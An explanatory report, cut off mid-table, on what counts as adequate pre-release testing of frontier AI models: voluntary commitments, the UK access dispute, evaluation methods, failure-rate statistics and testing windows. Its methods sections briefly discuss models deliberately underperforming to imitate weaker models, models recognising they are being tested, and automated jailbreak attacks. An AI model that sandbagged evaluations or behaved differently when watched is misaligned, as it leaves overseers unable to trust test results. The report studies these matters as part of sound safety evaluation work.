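# What counts as adequate testing of frontier AI models before release

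## What does the promise to test before release say?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Such models, including OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their makers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do until they have built it, and some possible surprises are dangerous, such as the ability to help someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Since 2023, AI companies and governments have broadly agreed that somebody should test these models for serious risks before public release, but they have agreed much less on what that testing involves.

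The term "frontier" has competing definitions. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) applies it to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) uses it for capable AI that could pose severe risks to public safety. Under the UK definition, a model stops being frontier once other models surpass it, even though it is still just as useful to someone trying to build a bomb.

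### How a model reaches the public, and who tests it

A company first trains the model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the data well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse some requests. The company saves copies during training, called checkpoints, and a checkpoint from March may behave quite differently from the model released in May. Before release, staff often use the model to write code or run experiments, a practice called internal deployment. The company also adds safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, and then releases the model through a chatbot, through a programming interface, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

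In the company safety policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares, evaluations typically take place during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, mostly in-house with a few outside contractors, according to Matt Clifford, who represented the British prime minister at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. He gave this evidence a week after the summit, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He doubted that companies would keep testing for that long under competition, because customers can't use a product while it is being tested.

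Companies do much of the testing themselves. They may also bring in external evaluators, either private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research or government bodies. The government bodies include the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes evaluators who check a company's safety conclusions by another method from those who provide specialist knowledge or extra staff, and only the first group gives a second opinion.

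Emran Mian, a senior British official who appeared before the committee alongside Clifford, gave the usual case for having one, which is that companies are rushing to market and should not be "marking their own homework". Clifford added that private firms do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly.

### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) is the earliest of the founding texts. In its preamble, the Biden administration declared that companies must make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and that this includes "external testing". In the list of their own commitments that follows, the companies promised "internal and external red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm) for "all major public releases of new models within scope".

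That list never uses the word "before". A later item, on reporting, mentions tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", which would make little sense if the tests came after deployment, so the natural reading is still that testing comes first. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) reported a firmer version, in which the companies would test their systems "before their release".

The word "external" is even looser. The only explanation given is that the companies would draw on "independent domain experts", and a company could meet that by paying a few biologists for a day's work. The Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) immediately pointed out that the commitments called for some third-party oversight without naming who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

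The promise also left out some models. In July the commitments covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples, so a newcomer's model that only equalled GPT-4 was excluded. Two months later, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the point of comparison to the most advanced model "produced by the company making the commitment". This brought in companies behind the leaders but created another gap, because "produced" includes models that were never released. A company that kept its strongest model in-house and sold a weaker one could claim, on a literal reading, that the weaker one was out of scope.

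### Bletchley Park

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, countries but not companies signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. Its passage on testing assigns developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourages "context-appropriate transparency".

The more relevant text came from the second day, when a smaller group of governments met company leaders. The UK, as chair, published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023). *Safety Testing* says those present "recognised the importance of" collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, and acknowledged that new models should be rigorously assessed "before and after they are deployed". It also says that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing, and that governments have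 an "increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations happen.

The statement is clearer about timing than the White House list, and it includes governments as testers, or at least as sponsors of tests. But no company commits in it to hand over a model, and the word "access" does not appear. Governments' role in external evaluation covers, in the first instance, models "developed within their countries", and most of the companies in the room were American. A separate clause preserves other governments' responsibility to protect their own citizens but creates no procedure for doing so.

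### Seoul

Six months later, at the AI Seoul Summit, companies signed a more detailed list of commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, has the full wording. The signatories promised to assess risks "before deploying that model or system, and, as appropriate, before and during training". The promise to assess risks before deployment is the plainest in any of the three texts. The qualifier "as appropriate" applies only to assessments before and during training.

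The phrase "as appropriate" also weakens the part about outsiders. Companies "should" consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", and the possible external sources include independent evaluators, a company's "home government" (where it has its headquarters) and other bodies which that government thinks suitable. The companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all," outside parties take part in assessing risk, so a company could keep that promise by saying that it used no external evaluator.

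One reasonable argument for drafting the promise loosely is that nobody in 2023 knew how to test a frontier model well; the White House commitments describe evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry". A fixed procedure would have locked in weak methods, and might have led companies to focus on passing the test instead of looking for problems. The British government took the same view, writing in its survey of emerging practices that companies would be "best placed to determine their applicability". Uncertainty about method explains why a text would not prescribe particular tests. But it does not seem to explain why the company with a product to launch should also decide whether outside testing is appropriate at all, insofar as a text can set who decides, or how much notice outsiders get, without setting how they test.

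### Five questions the texts leave open

Most of the later quarrels come down to things on which the three texts are silent or vague.

- How long must testing last? None of them sets a minimum. OpenAI's six months with GPT-4 and a single weekend would both count as assessment before deployment.
- What must testers get? An "external evaluation" could mean a chat window with every safeguard running, a version with the safeguards removed, or the weights. It could also mean an early checkpoint that the company then goes on training.
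- What must the tests look for? The White House list runs from weapons and hacking to bias and self-replication, and the Bletchley statement concentrates on "potentially harmful capabilities". None of the texts expressly requires tests of what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving its users.
- When does the obligation begin? "Deploying" might mean release to the public or first use by staff. The UK government had already warned in October 2023 that a high-risk system could do damage "during internal deployment", yet the Seoul commitments leave the word undefined.
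- What must the company disclose, and when? In the White House list companies promised reports on significant public releases, with no deadline, and could hold back dangerous findings that it would be irresponsible to publish. The Seoul text has an exception for sensitive commercial information where disclosure would do disproportionate harm.

Outsiders soon proposed answers. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) quotes the Seoul wording in its title and lists what a company might report, including which outside bodies it has contracted to evaluate a model and how many weeks or months they will have. Companies' own safety frameworks, the European Union's Code of Practice, a US federal order and several state laws have since provided other answers, which are not all consistent.

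### The dispute over British access

The first public argument about the promise was over whether companies had made it, a more basic question than any of the five. The British government believed that leading developers had agreed to let its new institute test models before release, but by the spring of 2024 most of them appeared not to be doing so.

The government's belief had two sources, which are easily confused. In the summer of 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that three leading companies had agreed to give a British taskforce, the forerunner of the institute, access to their models. The second source was the Bletchley summit. In the press release that closed it, the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Sunak described a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together "before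 and after they are released". Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* that Sunak had announced early access but that "details were light".

Ministers and officials gave more detail over the following week. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing for the most extreme risks before releasing their next generation of models. Asked whether developers had promised full access, he said that in the statement from the summit's second day "they agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing", but the statement contains no such clause. He acknowledged that the agreement was not binding and that companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He also said that the access contracts with the three companies from the summer were still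 under negotiation, and that the UK was not asking for the weights. The next day, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told MPs of an agreement on government-led testing before deployment.

The companies' public statements were more careful. The same press release quotes the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Both welcomed the institute, and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentioned handing over an unreleased model.

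In April 2024 Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, asked Donelan in the Commons whether the institute had had access to the models that developers were about to release, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". Donelan replied that the institute was testing before and after deployment "in line with the agreement", but that naming the models would reveal commercially sensitive information (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. His objection was practical and does not show what Anthropic thought it had agreed to. The trade publication UC Today reported that some companies also wanted to know what would happen if a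 model failed the institute's tests. The question was reasonable, because the institute was not a regulator and had disclaimed any responsibility for release decisions.

The AI Security Institute gave a more positive account. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies since "the testing agreement at Bletchley". But he described that agreement as one to "collaborate on safety evaluations", which falls short of a right to see every new model. In a statement after the Seoul summit, recorded in Hansard's *AI Seoul Summit*, a minister described a still weaker commitment, in which the companies had accepted at Bletchley "the principle that states have a role" in testing. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), by contrast, reported as fact that four developers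 had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. When the magazine asked the government about the lack of access, a spokesperson replied that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

Clark's committee, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* at the end of May 2024. The MPs asked the government to name any developer that had refused access, saying that a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley. They were prudent to write "reported", because the report's earlier account of what the companies had agreed is a quotation from a witness, Clifford. Its footnote cites the official summit statement, which does not contain his description.

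The best argument for the government's reading is that a tester can't collaborate on testing a model before deployment without using it, so access was implied. The unpublished agreements with the three companies may also have contained clearer promises. But the published text doesn't commit any company to giving the UK anything, and it directs American developers first to the US government. The government was therefore claiming more than the public record supports. Without the private agreements, outsiders can't tell whether the companies broke a promise.

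The new Labour government answered the committee in January 2025. According to a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government accepted that AI needed specific legislation and intended to introduce some after a consultation. The consultation would cover how the law should capture the most powerful models. That October a minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a parliamentary question on whether testing before deployment should become mandatory. Narayan replied that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, some before release and some after, "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", according to the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

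## What can testing before release show?

Whether a set of tests is adequate depends on what the results are for. A few days of automated tests might be enough to warn a government that a model's hacking ability has jumped, but far too little to assure the public that the model is safe.

### Four purposes

The most immediate use of testing is to help a company decide whether to release a model. The company needs the results while it can still add a safeguard or postpone the launch. It should also decide beforehand which results would change its plans, because a team with a launch date can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result.

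Outsiders also test a model to check what the company claims about it. They need to choose some of the risks and tests themselves, and to see the company's results and methods so they can compare them with their own. They could do this after release, but by then customers will have relied on the company's claims.

Governments want early warning of dangerous abilities in AI models. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British institute AISI's account of its first year, recommends tests that measure how close a model is to such an ability, for example by giving marks for partly finished tasks. A government also needs to repeat its tests across many models to see a trend, and it may use secret information about weapons and attackers. It doesn't have to publish anything, and it may learn enough from testing an unfinished model.

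Public trust requires publication. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that powerful systems need consistent checks against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". But developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and a good score then means little. Kaur (2026) proposes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that independent bodies keep some test questions under controlled access. The public would have to trust those bodies, but the bodies could still publish their methods, the number of trials and the results.

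AISI considered the science too immature for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe. Even when a test is fully published, readers can therefore trust only that someone competent looked for particular dangers and reported what they found.

### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation, meaning a test of what a model can do, starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and which steps they would find hardest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives an example in which experts believe novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack practical laboratory skill. Evaluators would then test whether a model can help a novice complete laboratory procedures. If the main obstacle is actually obtaining the materials, even a well-run test would measure the wrong capability.

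Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they choose stand-in tasks, such as exam questions or a harmless procedure that needs similar skills. To test hacking, AISI often hides a piece of text, called a flag, in a computer system and checks whether the model can find it. It also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI found that a model's results vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the others.

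The evaluators then try to get the model to show its full ability, a process called elicitation. They rewrite the prompts, adjust the model's settings, train it further on similar tasks or work around its safeguards. They may also build software around the model, known as a scaffold or harness, that lets it use tools, browse the internet and try again after a mistake. Elicitation can make a model seem more capable than it is if the evaluators tune their methods on the tasks they use for the final test. AISI keeps two separate sets of tasks for this reason.

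A test that asks a model to find a hidden flag is easy to score. A long answer about virology needs an expert to mark it, or another AI model with a marking guide, and automated marking can be badly wrong. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, ran 225 automated attacks on each of two older models, trying to extract harmful instructions. An AI grader counted 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but one of the researchers read those responses and found no usable harmful content in any of them. For GPT-4o, the grader's figure was 61% and the researcher's was 46%. Only one person read the responses, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Three automated graders with a more careful marking guide put the Claude figure between about 2% and 12%, still far below 40%.

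Finally, someone compares the result with a threshold, usually an ability that the company has identified in its safety framework as too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. The cheapest comparison is with an older model. If the new model is weaker in every respect than one already judged safe enough, the company may stop there. Otherwise, it can test for the particular skill that experts think attackers lack. The most direct and expensive method is to have novices attempt a simulated version of the attack, some with the model and some without, and measure the difference in how well they do.

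Test scores often don't correspond clearly to a framework's thresholds. A framework might forbid "significant help" to novices, for example, and no score corresponds exactly to significant help. AISI wants evaluators to define in advance which results would count as crossing each threshold, but it described this as a long-term ambition.

### Why failing a test is weak evidence of inability

A false negative is a test result that misses an ability the model has. For dangerous abilities this is the more worrying kind of error, because it can lead a company to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

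AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, show how hard it is to interpret a failure. The model completed one cyber range, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, but failed another, Cooling Tower, which covers attacks on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts of the range. Its performance on the cyber ranges was also still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6. Because the checkpoints differed, the later success doesn't prove that the earlier one could have completed Cooling Tower, but it does show that the first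 result wasn't a ceiling for Mythos Preview.

Small token budgets cause many such failures. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while another did so on only 19% of its failures. A token limit can therefore also distort comparisons between models. In the same tests, the gains from a larger budget slowed markedly after about 150,000 tokens. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers budgets from ten to a thousand times the published defaults, concludes that tests with small budgets can miss abilities that appear only with larger ones, and that they may miss more as models advance.

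The harness, the software around the model, matters at least as much. Riegler and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 computer tasks, depending on the harness. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR found better elicitation changed the results on some tasks much more than a newer version of the model did.

A capability evaluation therefore gives a lower bound on a model's ability. If the model completes an attack, it has at least that much ability, but if it fails, the evaluators know only that they did not get it to succeed with their methods and budget. Riegler and colleagues want companies to publish their results as lower bounds and to state the conditions under which they obtained them.

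Evaluators arguably need to know only what realistic attackers could get out of a model, not its absolute limit. A company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes this approach, matching the resources spent on elicitation to those of the attackers in its threat model. This works reasonably well when the attackers are novices, but less well when they are governments or large criminal groups, whose resources evaluators may be unable to match. It also works less well for a model that stays in circulation for years while people keep finding better ways to use it.

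Evaluators can also check their own methods. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means trying the procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a team finds the ability in 90% of attempts on dangerous models and wrongly reports it in 10% of attempts on safe ones. If the team then finds nothing in a new model, that result is nine times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to give equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. More generally, evaluators often gain more from better elicitation than from more questions.

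A positive control is useful only if the new model responds to the test as the reference model did, but a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a model can imitate a weaker model exactly if it can draw every distinction its evaluator draws. In that case, tests of behaviour alone cannot set an upper limit on the model's ability unless the model cooperates. The proof does not show how often real models hide their abilities in this way.

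### What 300 clean runs prove

Many safety questions are about frequency rather than ability, such as how often a model's safeguards let a harmful request through. Testers typically try some requests, see no failures and report that the model passed. They can calculate how much that result shows about the failure rate.

Suppose that each run fails with probability p, and that the runs are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the chance of another. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving gives

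p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 runs in about one test out of twenty. At that rate, it would fail 10,000 times in a million uses, and an attacker who could make 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

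Kaur calculated how often a model would pass with no failures, given its true failure rate and the size of the test. The smallest test below has 520 prompts, like AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. The next has 2,100, like the largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined.

| True failure rate | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
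| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A clean test result is strong evidence about common failures. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure as one that fails 1% of the time. Kaur uses this to answer critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, and the answer seems right for everyday harms. But a clean result provides almost no evidence about rare harms, because a model that fails 0.05% of the time is only about 1.3 times as likely to pass the same test as one that fails 0.1% of the time.

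How rare a failure must be depends on how much harm it does. A company might tolerate one rude reply in a thousand conversations, but probably not one usable weapon recipe in a thousand requests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that it takes about three billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails no more than once in a billion runs. Programmers can reduce that number for ordinary software by proving mathematically that most of a program cannot fail and testing only the rest. Nobody has such proofs for frontier models, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that these systems will avoid particular harmful behaviours.

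Even the 1% bound depends on assumptions that real tests often break. Test writers tend to produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 runs are then equivalent to about 88 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. The effective number of trials shrinks even more in expert testing, because a specialist who tries a hundred prompts, each building on the last, has carried out one trial.

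The test must also resemble actual use. Three hundred runs without a failure in English put no limit on the failure rate in a language that was rare in the training data. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, and attackers' requests may look more like the benchmarks. There is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. The model must also behave in the test as it would in use, and it may not if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

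Developers can also invalidate the calculation if they fix each failure, restart the count and stop at the first long clean stretch, because this gives them many chances at a lucky one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next run will reveal a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The bound remains valid however often developers look at the results. The basic version needs test inputs drawn from real use, though an extension covers other inputs if developers know how they differ from real use. The bound does not cover how much damage a new kind of failure would do.

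### Thresholds and safety cases

A company that tests against a threshold releases the model with ordinary safeguards if it falls below the threshold, and adds stronger ones before release if it falls above. A safety case is more demanding, because the company has to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular setting.

Suppose a company is testing whether its model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. With a threshold, the company reports that the model scored too low on laboratory tasks to cause concern. In a safety case, it would have to argue that the tasks match what a novice would need, that its testers elicited the model's abilities at least as well as an attacker could, and that filters and monitoring would catch most harmful requests if the testers were wrong. Critics could then challenge each of these claims.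 The threshold test relies on most of the same assumptions without stating them.

Thresholds do have the advantage that a company can commit to them before it sees the results. A safety case is a long document, usually written by people who want to launch the product, and a persuasive author can hide a weak step among strong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that there is no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions about acceptable risk before release. Without an independent reader, a safety case may be little more than the company's opinion.

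A threshold set in advance is probably enough for common harms, because tests can measure the failure rate directly. No feasible number of clean runs is enough for rare and catastrophic harms, so a company also has to argue from other evidence, such as limits on who gets access or obstacles that remain outside the computer. *What Lies Beyond Perception* implies that a company relying on behavioural tests alone to show that a model lacks an ability is also assuming that the model cooperated.

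### Is release the right moment to test?

Some critics would question the focus on release, because a model's abilities depend on the tools and software around it, and these keep changing after launch. Riegler and colleagues built a bug-finding system around a very small model, with 1.2 billion weights, and the system found all nine flaws planted in a test program. The model alone found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program. They had refined the system against that one program, so the result may not carry over to others. Still, testing only the model would have missed what the full system could do.

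Customers also change models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. AISI therefore suggests testing a model again after a major update, when a company connects it to new tools, or when outsiders find a better way to draw out its abilities.

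This is a good argument for testing after release, but a weaker one for testing less beforehand. Once a company has published a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored, and the company can't recall it. If a later test reveals a dangerous ability, the company can do very little about it. Riegler and colleagues have doubts about testing models in isolation, but they still want developers to do their elicitation before release whenever they will have no control over the model afterwards.

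A company that keeps the weights on its own servers has more room for error. It can begin with a small group of users, watch what they do and withdraw the model if necessary. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers to comply with a US export-control order. Withdrawing a model doesn't reverse harm already done, since a user who has obtained a working attack keeps it. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for open weights, and for closed models it grows with the damage someone could do before the company notices.

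## How long must testing last?

The White House, Bletchley and Seoul texts set no minimum testing period, and outside evaluators have had anything from three working days to several weeks with a new model. In 2026, UK AISI did not get access to one of Anthropic's strongest models before its release.

Published figures are hard to compare because some measure how long evaluators had access, some how long they spent testing, and others the time between first access and launch. Suppose a company opens access on a Monday, the evaluators get their software working with the model by Wednesday, access closes on Friday, and the model launches ten days later. The company could truthfully report five days of access, three days of testing, or two weeks between first access and launch.

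### Documented testing windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects figures that companies and evaluators had published up to the spring of 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the entries need checking. Those for four releases match the original documents, which are OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, its joint card for o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, and METR's log of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A system card is a company's report on a model's tests and safeguards. The table's last row comes from Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), which relied on the Financial Times.

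A dash means that the source gives no figure.

| Model and launch | Outside tester | Time with access | Time spent testing | First access to launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Recruited experts | – | – | Up to 7 months, counting from the start of recruitment | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | External groups | "A number of weeks" | – | – | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | Early March to late June, partly after launch | – | About 2.5 months | miclchen |
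| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | – | 6 days | 9 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – | About a week | OpenAI, METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | Mostly one week | – | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | – | OpenAI, miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | – | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | miclchen |
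| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | – | Under a week | 7 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | – | 2 weeks | – | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | – | 8 days | 11 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – | – | miclchen |
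| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | – | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | – | 8 days | – | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | UK AISI | None before launch | None before launch | – | Ticong |

Apollo Research also received Claude Opus 4.6, twelve days before launch, and declined to give a formal assessment.

The table can't yield an average, because many other models had outside tests whose length nobody disclosed. Durations are missing for some of the newest evaluations. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations up to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 without saying how long they took. In its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed the access it received but not how long that access lasted.

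Documented testing periods have risen and fallen rather than steadily declined. METR had a week with GPT-4.5. About five months later, it received GPT-5 four weeks before launch, the longest documented lead time among recent models. UK AISI then tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days and its successor for three working days.

It is sometimes unclear whether a testing period is given in calendar days or working days. OpenAI says METR tested o3 for 15 days, while METR says three weeks. These figures agree if OpenAI meant working days. Otherwise they differ by almost a week.

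### The Financial Times report

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change "reckless" and thought this was a time for more caution, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints it gave testers were nearly identical to the final models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

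The comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat unfair. Its six months included OpenAI's in-house testing, whereas the "days" are how long individual testers had. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch but did not say how long any of them spent with it. METR spent at least 15 days testing o3 shortly before its launch.

METR was not satisfied, however. It had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, and it expected that more elicitation could raise the scores, according to the extract in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. With GPT-4.5, METR ran what OpenAI described as "quick experiments", using a scaffold tuned for a different model, o1. The newspaper's sources also complained about tests for biological weapons. In City AM's version, some researchers believed that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously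 for such risks, which is hard to reconcile with the six sets of questions on biological threats in the GPT-4.5 card. The Decoder has a narrower version, about tests in which OpenAI trains a model further on specialist data to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI had published a result of this kind for GPT-4o but none for its newer models. It answered that no standard requires such training and that it documents its methods openly. The narrower complaint is more plausible, because tests that require assembling data and training the model first are easily dropped when the schedule is short.

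### Twenty business days

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, describes "at least 20 business days" of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure. Its drafters, as quoted by miclchen, wrote that the stages of an evaluation often need that long when the system is "substantially novel", so the figure is an estimate of workload that anyone can check by listing the work involved.

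The words "most" and "often" in the two texts allow a shorter period for a quick method, such as a fixed set of automated questions. They also imply that some risks need longer than 20 days. AEF-1's figure does not apply to a minor update of a familiar model.

GPT-5 is the only release since the start of 2025 for which the table shows at least 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, and only if the count runs from first access to launch. METR received its first checkpoint on Thursday 10 July, and OpenAI launched the model exactly 20 business days later, on Thursday 7 August. METR's testing took three of those four weeks. UK AISI had three business days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the 20-day benchmark. That doesn't by itself put Anthropic in breach of the Code, because a company can argue that a particular risk or method falls outside the "most" that the benchmark covers.

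### From 90 days to "up to 30"

In the United States, industry and government bargained over the number of days. President Donald Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. According to the lobbying firm BGR, the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it more widely, and some industry officials wanted 14. The law firm Pillsbury also gives the 90-day figure, citing press reports about earlier drafts. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. Neither firm mentions an estimate of how long the government's tests would take.

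The European figure is a minimum and the American one is a maximum, though they are almost the same length, since 30 calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days. A developer that gives the US government a model for one day has stayed within "up to 30 days", and one that gives it nothing has broken no rule, because the American scheme is voluntary.

The American period also ends before the public launch, when the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. If those partners then use the model for several weeks, testers have more time before everyone else gets it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in roughly this way. At the government's request, it began on 26 June with a limited preview for a small group of partners and planned general release in the following weeks, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). A staged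 release like this lets some users have the model during the extra testing time, but they may be busy using it and do little systematic testing.

### What one week forces out

According to METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November, ten days after receiving the first checkpoint.

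Everything in the published report dates from after the warning about the bug, except the results that METR attributes to the early checkpoint. With seven days of access, as it had for GPT-4.5, METR would have run out of time before anyone told it to start again.

The schedule below is a hypothetical example for a small team that has already written its tasks and is testing how well a model does long software jobs. The durations are assumptions.

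| Stage | Work | Full schedule, working days | One week, working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Connect the model to the test software, check its tools, try out prompts | 2 | 1 |
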